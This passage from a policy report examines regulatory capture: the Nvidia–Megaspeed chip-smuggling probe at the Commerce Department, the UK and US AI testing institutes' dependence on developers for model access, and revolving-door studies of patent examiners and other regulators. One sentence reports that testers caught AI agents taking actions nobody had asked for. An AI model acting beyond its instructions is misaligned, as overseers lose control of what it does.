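The government has confirmed the first part of the story. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published on November 16, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed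 its chief executive, Alice Huang.

The investigators depended on Nvidia for some of their evidence, since only Nvidia had full records of its own sales. Megaspeed was the suspect, and Nvidia was its supplier and a witness. But Nvidia also had an interest in the result, because a finding that Megaspeed had sent chips to China would raise questions about how carefully Nvidia had checked its customer.

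The disputed events began in the late summer of 2025. According to Yildirim's summary of a Bloomberg report, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler to ask whether BIS was involved in the Singapore authorities' detention of Alice Huang. In August Teter also emailed the BIS agents on the case to say that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them.

Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), which quotes the New York Times report at length, explains why the emails alarmed the agents. Investigators often talk to companies about cases that concern them, but here Nvidia was invoking the name of the agents' own boss. Some unnamed officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case. The Times did not establish what had led Teter to get in touch.

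The agents refused to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails to Kessler. Stanciuc (2026), citing the same report in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, writes that Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book. This detail, which favours Kessler, also comes from an unnamed official. YAC News reports that, according to a Commerce official, Kessler did not tell the agents to share information with Nvidia.

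According to Yildirim's summary of Bloomberg's account, BIS staff faced restrictions on their work after Teter's call and had to send all their requests to Nvidia through Kessler. YAC News also mentions an order not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. Commerce has not said who gave these instructions, on what authority, or whether they slowed the investigation. YAC News points out that the timing does not prove that the call caused the instructions.

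The restrictions could have an innocent reason, since a single point of contact avoids conflicting messages when a company has spoken separately to an agency's head and to its investigators. But here the contact was Kessler, the official whose conversations with Nvidia had worried the agents. A deputy who had not been part of those conversations, or a government lawyer, would have been a safer choice.

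Later in 2025 the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work, then took over the case. People familiar with the transfer told the Times it was meant to protect the investigation from any compromise. In their joint statement, the two departments confirm that Justice is leading a criminal investigation but do not mention the emails, the call or the pause. They say the handover followed the June inspection and credit the case to the "excellent work" of Lutnick's department.

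The confusion may have reduced the help Singapore received. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline of press reports and official records, the Singaporean government asked the United States for help in September 2025 and said it had received "limited information or assistance".

Everyone accused of impropriety has denied it. A BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" (AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). In the same story, Nvidia said it answers officials' questions and asks them for guidance, and Megaspeed said it obeys US export rules. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and nobody has established any wrongdoing by Nvidia.

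The public might never have heard of any of this without a personal scandal. In early November 2026, Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is no relation and whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies it. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Teter had not known about the affair. The board opened an investigation, Jensen Huang resigned later that month, and the board soon brought him back.

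### The other smuggling cases

Megaspeed was one of many inquiries. On December 3, 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) alleged that dozens of Commerce investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Investigators reportedly grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI.

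The government's own figures are evidence against this. In the joint statement, Commerce and Justice say prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged seventeen people in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. They also say Commerce's penalties for export violations have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration.

Both accounts could be true. Justice Department prosecutors bring criminal charges, so six successful investigations would not show that Commerce was pursuing its own cases. If agents were taking their evidence to the FBI, some of the charges might have come from cases Commerce had neglected. One or two large settlements can also sharply raise the total for penalties, which covers every kind of export. A better measure would be how many chip cases BIS opened each year, how many it closed without action, and why, but BIS has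 not published those figures.

Other parts of the government have distanced themselves from Commerce. The Standard's *US Treasury chief blames Commerce Dept for failure in Nvidia scandal* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "Commerce has the pen" and that reporters should ask Commerce about its internal processes. Public Trust Tracker cites a report that the Treasury had pushed to blacklist Megaspeed. It also quotes Trump as saying of Lutnick's role, "He might have delayed it." If the Treasury did push for the blacklisting, a department well placed to see suspicious payments wanted action but could not get it because another department controlled the process.

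### Huang before the Senate

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, two days after House lawmakers had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The admission matters because Nvidia benefits commercially if people believe existing controls are working.

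Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang did not accept that Nvidia was to blame. He said the company had complied with export controls and had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. The smuggling happened further along the supply chain, after computer makers had built the chips into servers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about the companies that rent out computing power, Huang answered that their customers are not Nvidia's customers, so it is hard to know who ultimately uses the chips.

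This fairly describes a weakness in controls that apply at the point of sale. Renewing chip licences regularly would partly fix it, but would not by itself reveal a Chinese company renting time on a properly licensed chip in Malaysia. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, raised that kind of remote use in his opening statement, printed in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

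Huang offered two remedies. Nvidia had created new positions to oversee compliance and national security, and it had deployed its chip-tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, though Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept the tool. The people in those positions could help, but they work for Nvidia. Huang said the company was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent press reports. Nvidia apparently knew less about its customer's affiliates than journalists did, so a regulator relying on Nvidia's knowledge would have missed them too.

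The hearing also revealed that Trump had telephoned Huang twice during the short period out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about a return. These favours came from the White House rather than BIS, but an agent deciding how hard to press Nvidia for records would have known what the president thought of its chief executive.

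On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The committee authorised a subpoena for Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. His evidence should be more useful than Huang's on the central question of what happened inside Commerce.

### Whether this amounts to capture

Carpenter and Moss's test starts with a clear statement of the public interest, which is easy to give in the Megaspeed case. The United States restricts these chips to keep them from China's military, so investigators who suspect smuggling should be free to follow the evidence.

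It is harder to show that policy shifted away from that interest. Commerce stopped work, but the Justice Department carried on with stronger powers, and a criminal conviction would hurt Megaspeed more than a fine from BIS. More than a year after Teter's emails, there are still no charges. The investigators may have lost time and knowledge when the case changed hands, or it may only be that an international smuggling case takes years to build.

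Nobody disputes that Nvidia's Teter contacted the department. If the Times's sources are right, the contact led to the transfer because it alarmed officials, not because it persuaded them. A company that wanted to bury the case is unlikely to have planned its transfer to criminal prosecutors. The restrictions on BIS staff are more serious. If agents needed Kessler's approval before they could ask Nvidia for records, a political appointee could decide how much evidence the case would contain. Laffont and Tirole's model addresses this danger, that an agency will not pass on what it could prove. Only Commerce's own records or sworn testimony could settle whether the restrictions came about because Nvidia wanted them.

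The evidence on the stalled cases is nearly the reverse. If dozens of investigations did stop, policy moved a long way from the public interest. But the published allegations concern interference by Lutnick and other officials, and they do not show that Nvidia asked for it. The administration had its own reasons to go easy on China in 2025. That November, as part of a trade truce, BIS put a one-year suspension on a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted companies. If the cases stalled for those reasons, that was not capture by industry.

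Nvidia's influence is most visible in the decision to let more chips into China. Huang argued for it openly, the president listened to him, and the company got much of what it wanted. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has demanded answers about the loosening of export controls and what he calls Nvidia's "influence campaign". The disagreement is over what serves the public interest. Huang told the Senate that American companies should be free to compete abroad with older generations of chips if the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable". People who have never taken money from Nvidia hold each view, and some of them think sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

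Nobody has yet proved capture. There is better evidence about how influence was exerted, or at least attempted. Every published account describes it as going through political appointees and the president. No report describes a career investigator who did Nvidia a favour or hoped for a job there, and Public Trust Tracker notes that there is no record of a payment to any official. The agents resisted the contact. However, much of this comes from current and former officials, who have an interest in presenting the staff well and their superiors badly.

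It is more practical for a company to go through appointees than through agents. Dozens of agents may work on smuggling cases, and the company would have to win over each one separately, at some risk of exposure. One under secretary can restrict them all with an instruction that sounds like ordinary management. Rules on gifts or later employment would not have covered anything Teter is said to have done. A key-holding body would also need safeguards for its leadership, such as a rule barring its head from discussing an open case with a company that has an interest in it, or a public log of every such conversation.

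### Which checks worked

The agents' refusal was the earliest check and one of the most effective. They turned down the meeting and sent the emails to their superiors, so Kessler had to answer. If the unnamed official's account is accurate, Kessler's reply committed the under secretary to leaving the case alone, and the emails gave reporters and Congress something definite to ask about later. But the staff could not refuse an order to route their requests through Kessler or restart a paused investigation.

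Commerce was not the only agency able to pursue smugglers, so investigators who lost confidence in their own department could take their evidence to the Justice Department or the FBI. That option would be more limited with chip licences. The FBI could investigate a company that was misusing its chips, but it could not withhold the company's next licence unless it also held a key. Bessent's remark about the pen would apply with more force to a licensing key, since no other department could sign in the holder's place. Requiring signatures from two agencies under different cabinet secretaries would restore some of the protection, though both secretaries would still answer to the same president.

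With licensed chips, the effect of a paused investigation would depend on a renewal rule written beforehand. If software renewed licences automatically unless an official objected, a stalled inquiry would leave the suspect's chips running, just as they do now. If a senior official had to approve each renewal during an open smuggling case and sign the reasons for it, inaction would stop the chips. That rule would hurt honest customers whenever an investigator was slow, so the licensing body would need a strict time limit and a quick appeal.

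Congress was slow to act but has since used its oversight powers. The Republican chairs of three House committees wrote to Huang on November 4, 2026, asking for a closed briefing. On November 19, two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had let Nvidia interfere with enforcement, and requested documents by December 1. As members of the minority, they could not force an answer, but that will change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Hostility to Huang at the Senate hearing was bipartisan, coming from both Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat. Warren said one of the main questions was why the government had let Huang put national security at risk, which concerns the conduct of officials as well as the company.

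The press did the most to expose the matter, but it needed officials willing to talk and a scandal that drew readers. Fifteen months passed between Teter's emails and the first detailed reports about them. A company with 18-day chip licences would have renewed them about 25 times in that time. Most disputes between a regulator and a chip owner will not involve an affair or a suspected spy, so an unusual phone call about one could easily stay unknown for longer than the chips last.

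## Government AI testing institutes and frontier developers

BIS controls where AI chips go but does not examine the models trained on them. Government testing institutes test new models, sometimes before release, to find out whether they could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work more closely with frontier developers than any other public bodies do, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

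### Budgets and legal powers

The UK and US institutes both date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The UK institute, part of the government's science department, is much larger and had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the UK government promised its institute a further £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If each employee of the US centre cost $250,000 a year with overheads, its whole allocation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

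The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, so its staff answer to the same secretary as BIS. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. No statute protects it, but a House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

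Neither institute can demand to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the UK institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In October, ministers proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The bill is not yet law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still lists the lack of statutory access to models and of a "power to stop" among the gaps in British policy.

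For now the government is relying on voluntary cooperation. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

### Access on the developers' terms

The institutes can test some models without the developer's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal numbers, and run it privately. The AI Security Institute tested two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in this way and found that their hacking abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institutes can also use publicly sold closed models, much as a customer would.

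Only the developer has a closed model before its release, so the developer decides when testers get it, for how long, and whether they also get a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US centre in August 2024 that covered models before and after release. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews as well. The UK government signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and the UK institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

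These arrangements guarantee little. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute, the first time it had left the institute out. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, adds that the company gave access to similar American organisations. Because Mythos 5.1 went only to approved partners, the institute could not simply buy access after the launch. The decision raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier AI, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

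Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If so, Anthropic may have been following Washington's wishes over Mythos 5.1 too, rather than avoiding scrutiny.

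The administration backed down after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on the Telegraph's reporting, says American developers may again share unreleased models with the institute. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, had lobbied for the change but would not promise it would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", he told Bloomberg.

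The episode shows how an institute could become compliant without anyone asking it to, although the pressure here came from the White House rather than from industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the UK institute's whole way of working as built around early access to models. An institute that works this way has a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant access, and its managers might hesitate over a harsh report a month before they need the next model.

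Developers would also lose by walking away. The UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, which the companies could then fix, and its approval of a company's openness helps that company when legislators are considering stricter rules. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest it could help set standards for British testing firms and do more research on verification. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, its free software for running tests.

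### Refusing a test and refusing a licence

A key-holding body would start from a stronger position than a testing institute. If a developer refuses a test today, it can release the model on schedule and the institute learns nothing. If a chip licence could be renewed only after the test, refusing would cost a large developer millions of dollars a day once its licences ran out. The body would also lose less from a dispute, because it would not need the developer's goodwill to keep operating.

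In June 2026 the United States used a comparable power against a developer when it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively barred foreign users from both models. Anthropic had to comply with those restrictions, though it could decline a British request for a test three months later.

A developer has far more reason to influence a body that can idle its data centres than an institute whose worst sanction is a critical report. The threat to shut them down must also be believable. If hospitals and ministries ran on a developer's models, officials might be reluctant to stop its chips, and the developer would know it. A body whose keys covered only chips in Britain would have little power over a company that trained its models in Texas.

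Officials who held a licensing key would still need specialists to design tests of whether a model was dangerous and to interpret the results. Most people with that experience have worked for frontier developers or could get jobs with them.

### Moves in both directions

Several of the institutes' senior scientists came from the companies whose models they test. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the UK institute's chief scientist. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led governance work at OpenAI. Christopher Summerfield, one of its research directors, had been at DeepMind.

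In the United States, Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the centre in April 2024. Christiano had earlier run a research team at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This experience made Christiano very well prepared to question a developer's engineers. Christiano also gave up a role as a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, to join the government.

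People have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, led it when it signed its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic within months to run a programme that promotes socially useful applications of its models. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK institute when he was prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity.

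Nobody has produced evidence that any of these people did a company a favour in office. The state does not build frontier models, so it cannot train its own experts on them. Without recruits from industry, the institutes would have to take developers' explanations on trust, which would leave them more exposed to information capture. But the same recruits may also arrive with friends at their old company and its view of which risks are serious, and this kind of cultural capture could affect an institute even if everyone in it was honest.

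The effect of hoping for a later job is harder to assess. A specialist in testing frontier models has perhaps half a dozen obvious employers outside government, and the institute tests models from most of them. A tester might go easy on a likely future employer, or might equally well look harder for flaws, because a developer's safety team would hire for that skill. Economists have tried to separate these effects using patent examiners' career records, but the testing institutes are too new and too small for a similar statistical study.

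### Pay and recruitment

The UK institute pays more than the civil service normally does. In 2025 it advertised its most senior technical posts at up to £145,000, more than half of which was a technical allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary. Anthropic commonly advertised base salaries above $300,000 (about £220,000) for comparable researchers, plus shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nonetheless credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government.

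Ordinary US federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025. Federal agencies can borrow specialists from universities and non-profits for a few years, but the law that allows this does not cover staff of private companies.

British departments can also hire specialists in weeks instead of months. Civil service rules normally require an open competition, but they make exceptions for appointments of up to two years and for secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff. Both arrangements are temporary. Someone who must leave within two years has more reason to think about the next employer than someone with a permanent post, and a seconded employee already knows who that employer will be. Higher pay in permanent jobs would cost more but avoid this problem.

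Raising the salaries of 100 specialists from £145,000 to £220,000 would cost £7.5 million a year before pensions and taxes, which is small compared with the value of what a licensing body would protect. The political obstacle is harder, because a minister would have to justify paying a tester more than the prime minister.

### Shares, recusal and later jobs

An official who used to work at a frontier developer may own shares in it worth more than their salary, which gives them a direct stake in its test results. US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that would affect a company if they are negotiating a job there or own shares in it, with exceptions for some small holdings. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials from working on matters involving a former employer for a year. British civil servants must declare shareholdings that could conflict with their duties,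 and their department decides whether they should sell or step aside. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, agreed to similar measures before taking charge of the UK institute's forerunner in 2023.

Recusal works badly in a small institute. A former DeepMind engineer who is recused from testing DeepMind's models can't help with the tests where their knowledge would be most useful. A shareholder in one developer may also benefit from a damaging report about another, so an official with shares in Anthropic would have to avoid work involving OpenAI as well. Requiring new staff to sell their shares would be simpler, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.

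The rules for officials who leave are weaker. In the United States, former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally handled. Senior ones must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. Neither restriction prevents them from taking a job with a company whose models they tested. British rules can impose a waiting period, but they have no statutory backing. The committee that advised on such moves told Sunak not to lobby the UK government for two years after leaving office, a period that ended in July 2026.

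### Whether companies have softened or blocked findings

Nobody has shown that either institute softened a published finding to please a developer. The UK institute has published conclusions that the industry would not have chosen. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. In a letter quoted in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute's directors also told Burnham that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it. Burnham had the letter published the next day.

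These warnings concern the whole industry, so no single company had much reason to resist them. A report about one company's product is a better test of independence. According to Stan, the institute has caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for. But its first results, published in May 2024, identified the five models only by colour, which spared their developers embarrassment and left the public unable to act on the results.

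The US centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing, and Congress began asking why in August 2026. ABC News also reports, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money.

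There is no public evidence that a developer asked the centre to stop publishing. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer was not trying to deprive it of resources. But an institute with no power to refuse anything may suit a developer, especially if its existence helps delay binding rules. The centre may also have stopped publishing because it had lost its director and other staff. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

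Confidentiality makes withheld findings hard to detect. A US official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, and neither institute has a general statutory right to publish what a developer shows it in confidence. What each institute may say about an unreleased model therefore depends partly on its agreements with developers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham on November 30 that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not name the evaluator. Some of the redacted text may have described security weaknesses that criminals could use, but readers could not tell such passages from merely embarrassing ones. The same problem would arise whenever a licensing body explained a refusal, unless the law let someone other than the applicant decide what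 to remove.

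## The US Patent Office and examiners' later employers

The US Patent and Trademark Office offers far more evidence than the AI testing institutes on whether the hope of a later job affects an official's decisions. It has thousands of examiners and publishes most of their decisions, and many examiners leave to work for law firms whose applications they used to judge. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, so approval is worth money to the applicant, as a chip licence would be.

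### How examiners work and where they go

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) describes patent examining as a job that gives junior staff a lot of freedom. The office recruits most examiners straight from university and assigns them to narrow technical units, one of which handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives. Each unit distributes applications among its examiners more or less at random. The examiner accepts or rejects the applicant's claims, the statements that define what the patent would cover. A first rejection is common, and the applicant can then narrow the claims and try again until the examiner grants the patent or the applicant gives up. A supervisor has to approve the result, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this approval mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy and need quick decisions from their units.

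Licence officers at a key-holding body would do work similar to a patent examiner's. Software could renew routine licences, but an officer would have to judge the difficult applications, such as one from a new data centre with unclear owners. Officers would need specialist knowledge and would decide one file at a time, and a supervisor might not have time to repeat their analysis.

The two jobs differ in who does the hiring. Even companies as large as General Electric leave most of their patent applications to outside law firms, and these firms hire examiners who leave the office. The cover sheet on the office's letters names the law firm and the examiner but not the inventor's company, so the firm knows who made each decision. The firm can also offer higher pay. At 2024 rates, an examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 including bonuses, while a patent lawyer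 can start on as much as $160,000.

### The difference in grant rates

Tabakovic and Wollmann assembled just over a million applications that the office decided between late 2001 and the end of 2015, along with the examiner, law firm and outcome for each. They found the examiners' later employers in the 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015 copies of the office's list of people licensed to file patents for others. Anyone who leaves to do this work has to be on it, and a check of a random 5% of examiners confirmed that the list was nearly complete. Examiners who later moved to private practice had decided 7% of the applications.

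Overall, 63% of applications led to a patent. Examiners who later left for private practice had grant rates 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firm that eventually hired them than for other firms. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for each examiner's usual grant rate and each firm's usual success rate.

The same examiners also granted patents to other applicants at a rate about 4.5 percentage points higher than their colleagues did. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to call this capture, since examiners who leave may differ in many ways from those who stay. Together, the two differences meant that a firm whose application happened to reach one of its future employees was about a quarter more likely to get the patent.

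### Separating favour from expertise

A higher grant rate does not prove favouritism. Tabakovic and Wollmann set out the difficulty in a simple equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is the protection an examiner gives a firm, and x is how much the examiner wants to work there. The other two terms cover what the examiner thinks the firm deserves, with η for reasons that might also make the firm an attractive employer and ε for the rest. Capture means θ is greater than zero, so wanting the job itself raises the grant rate. But if good firms file good applications and are also pleasant places to work, x and η rise together, and the grant rate will be higher for firms where examiners want to work even when θ is zero.

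Comparing each examiner with their own record on other firms, and each firm with its own record under other examiners, removes much of this problem. The result no longer depends on whether an expert examiner grants more patents to everybody or a firm always files good applications. Something special about a particular pair of examiner and firm could still affect it, so Tabakovic and Wollmann use four further tests to deal with that possibility.

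They first looked at firms that the examiner might have joined but didn't. People care where they work, so an examiner who took a job in Chicago had probably considered other Chicago firms. After excluding all applications from the hiring firm, they found that examiners' grant rates were 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city. A liking for the hiring firm would not explain this leniency towards its neighbours.

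The extra leniency towards the eventual employer also varied with the job market, averaging 7.4 points in years of weak private hiring and 16 points in years of strong hiring. The national economy affects how valuable it is for an examiner to be on good terms with a firm, but it should not affect the examiner's honest opinion of the firm's applications.

The decisions may also have come before the preference. An examiner who happened to receive several excellent applications from one firm might grant them and then decide to apply there. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann used the location of examiners' universities, which was settled before the examiners joined the office. Examiners who later left tended to find work near their old university, and they had granted more patents to firms close to it. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not favor firms near their universities, so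 loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation.

Finally, Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners approved more of a firm's applications because they were better. If so, the resulting patents should be at least as good as others, but patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Their claims were also broader. Examination normally adds about 65 words of qualification to a patent's shortest independent claim, but it added roughly 12 to 14 fewer when the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner. Citations are only a rough measure of quality, and errors in the claims data make the word counts less reliable, but both results point towards leniency.

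Together the tests make a strong case that the prospect of a job makes examiners more lenient. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because an examiner and a firm's lawyers who get on well in interviews may settle their differences more easily and later want to work together, without anyone seeking a favour. But that would not explain the leniency towards neighbouring firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann think the results could arise without a corrupt bargain, if examiners avoid annoying people they may soon ask for a job.

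These examiners seem to have done good work on applications from firms that did not later hire them. The patents they granted received 6% to 9% more citations than those their colleagues granted. A rule that kept such people out of the office might remove some bias but also lose some of the best examiners.

### Where ambition made officials tougher

The same hope of a private job appears to have had the opposite effect at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Nearly a third of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought a criminal case, and whether the SEC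 charged the chief executive.

SEC lawyers who left for private firms had won larger damages than those who did not, but their cases did not differ in how often they involved criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Those who joined a firm in the top quarter for this work had won 28% more in damages than those who joined a middling firm, and their cases were about 7% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. These firms had apparently hired the lawyers who had been toughest on companies.

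Able lawyers may simply win more cases and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues reply that the best lawyers should then have been tougher whichever firm they later joined, and that the results held after controlling for education and experience. On some measures, however, lawyers who later joined specialist firms were softer if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or if their next employer already had many former SEC staff. Contacts might be worth more than skill in court in those cases.

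Another major limitation is that the study covers only cases the SEC decided to bring, because the commission does not publish the names of companies it investigated and let go. The study therefore excludes any investigation that a lawyer dropped early, which could have been a much bigger favour to a future employer's client.

Evidence from banking is broader but less direct. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied online CVs from more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators (figure as quoted in Cochrane 2014). More people moved both into and out of regulatory jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, one would expect them to hire more regulators when enforcement was slack. Lucca and colleagues prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people join a regulator to learn skills that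 banks will pay for and learn more in busy periods. Because the data cover staff movements and not decisions about particular banks, they cannot rule out the kind of selective favour that Tabakovic and Wollmann found.

*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024), a more recent study of senior federal regulators' careers, also connects the revolving door with strictness. It found that regulators who moved between government and business were more active in making rules, enforced them more strictly and produced more complex regulation. Complexity can be another way to profit from public office, because companies will pay more for someone who understands complicated rules. A chip licensing official could add technical conditions to become more valuable to later employers and look admirably strict, while small companies struggled to comply.

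### What future employers reward

The patent office and the SEC plausibly differ because their staff's later employers sell different services. A patent firm charges clients for obtaining patents, so a lenient examiner helps it immediately. A defence firm charges clients for fighting the SEC, so it loses little when an SEC lawyer is hard on another firm's client, and it may gain business from frightened companies. Court records also name the SEC's lawyers and show what they won, so a tough lawyer can build a reputation that any firm can check. A patent examiner who rejects a weak claim gains almost no reputation outside the case.

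Insurance regulation in the United States fits the same explanation. Each state has a commissioner who decides when to examine an insurer's finances and how to respond to the findings. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, traced 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018 and found that nearly four in ten later worked in the industry. While in office, these commissioners carried out 9% fewer examinations a year than those who did not. Their examinations were also 7% less likely to make an insurer correct its accounts, and the gap was wider for large insurers, which are the most likely employers. An examination lasts eight months on average and can cost the insurer millions of dollars, so leaving a company alone is a valuable favour, and one that is hard to notice because there is no decision to criticise.

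Tenekedjieva offers a different explanation, that state regulators tend to be more lenient than federal ones. That would account for the contrast with the SEC and the bank studies, but not for the patent examiners, who are federal employees. The employer's interests and the visibility of the decision explain more of the cases. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, and a handful of agencies is too few to settle the question.

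### A key-holding body with few possible employers

A former patent examiner can choose among many law firms. Someone who had spent five years checking the firmware of AI chips would have far fewer options, most of them probably at one company. An official with fewer possible employers has more to lose by offending any one of them.

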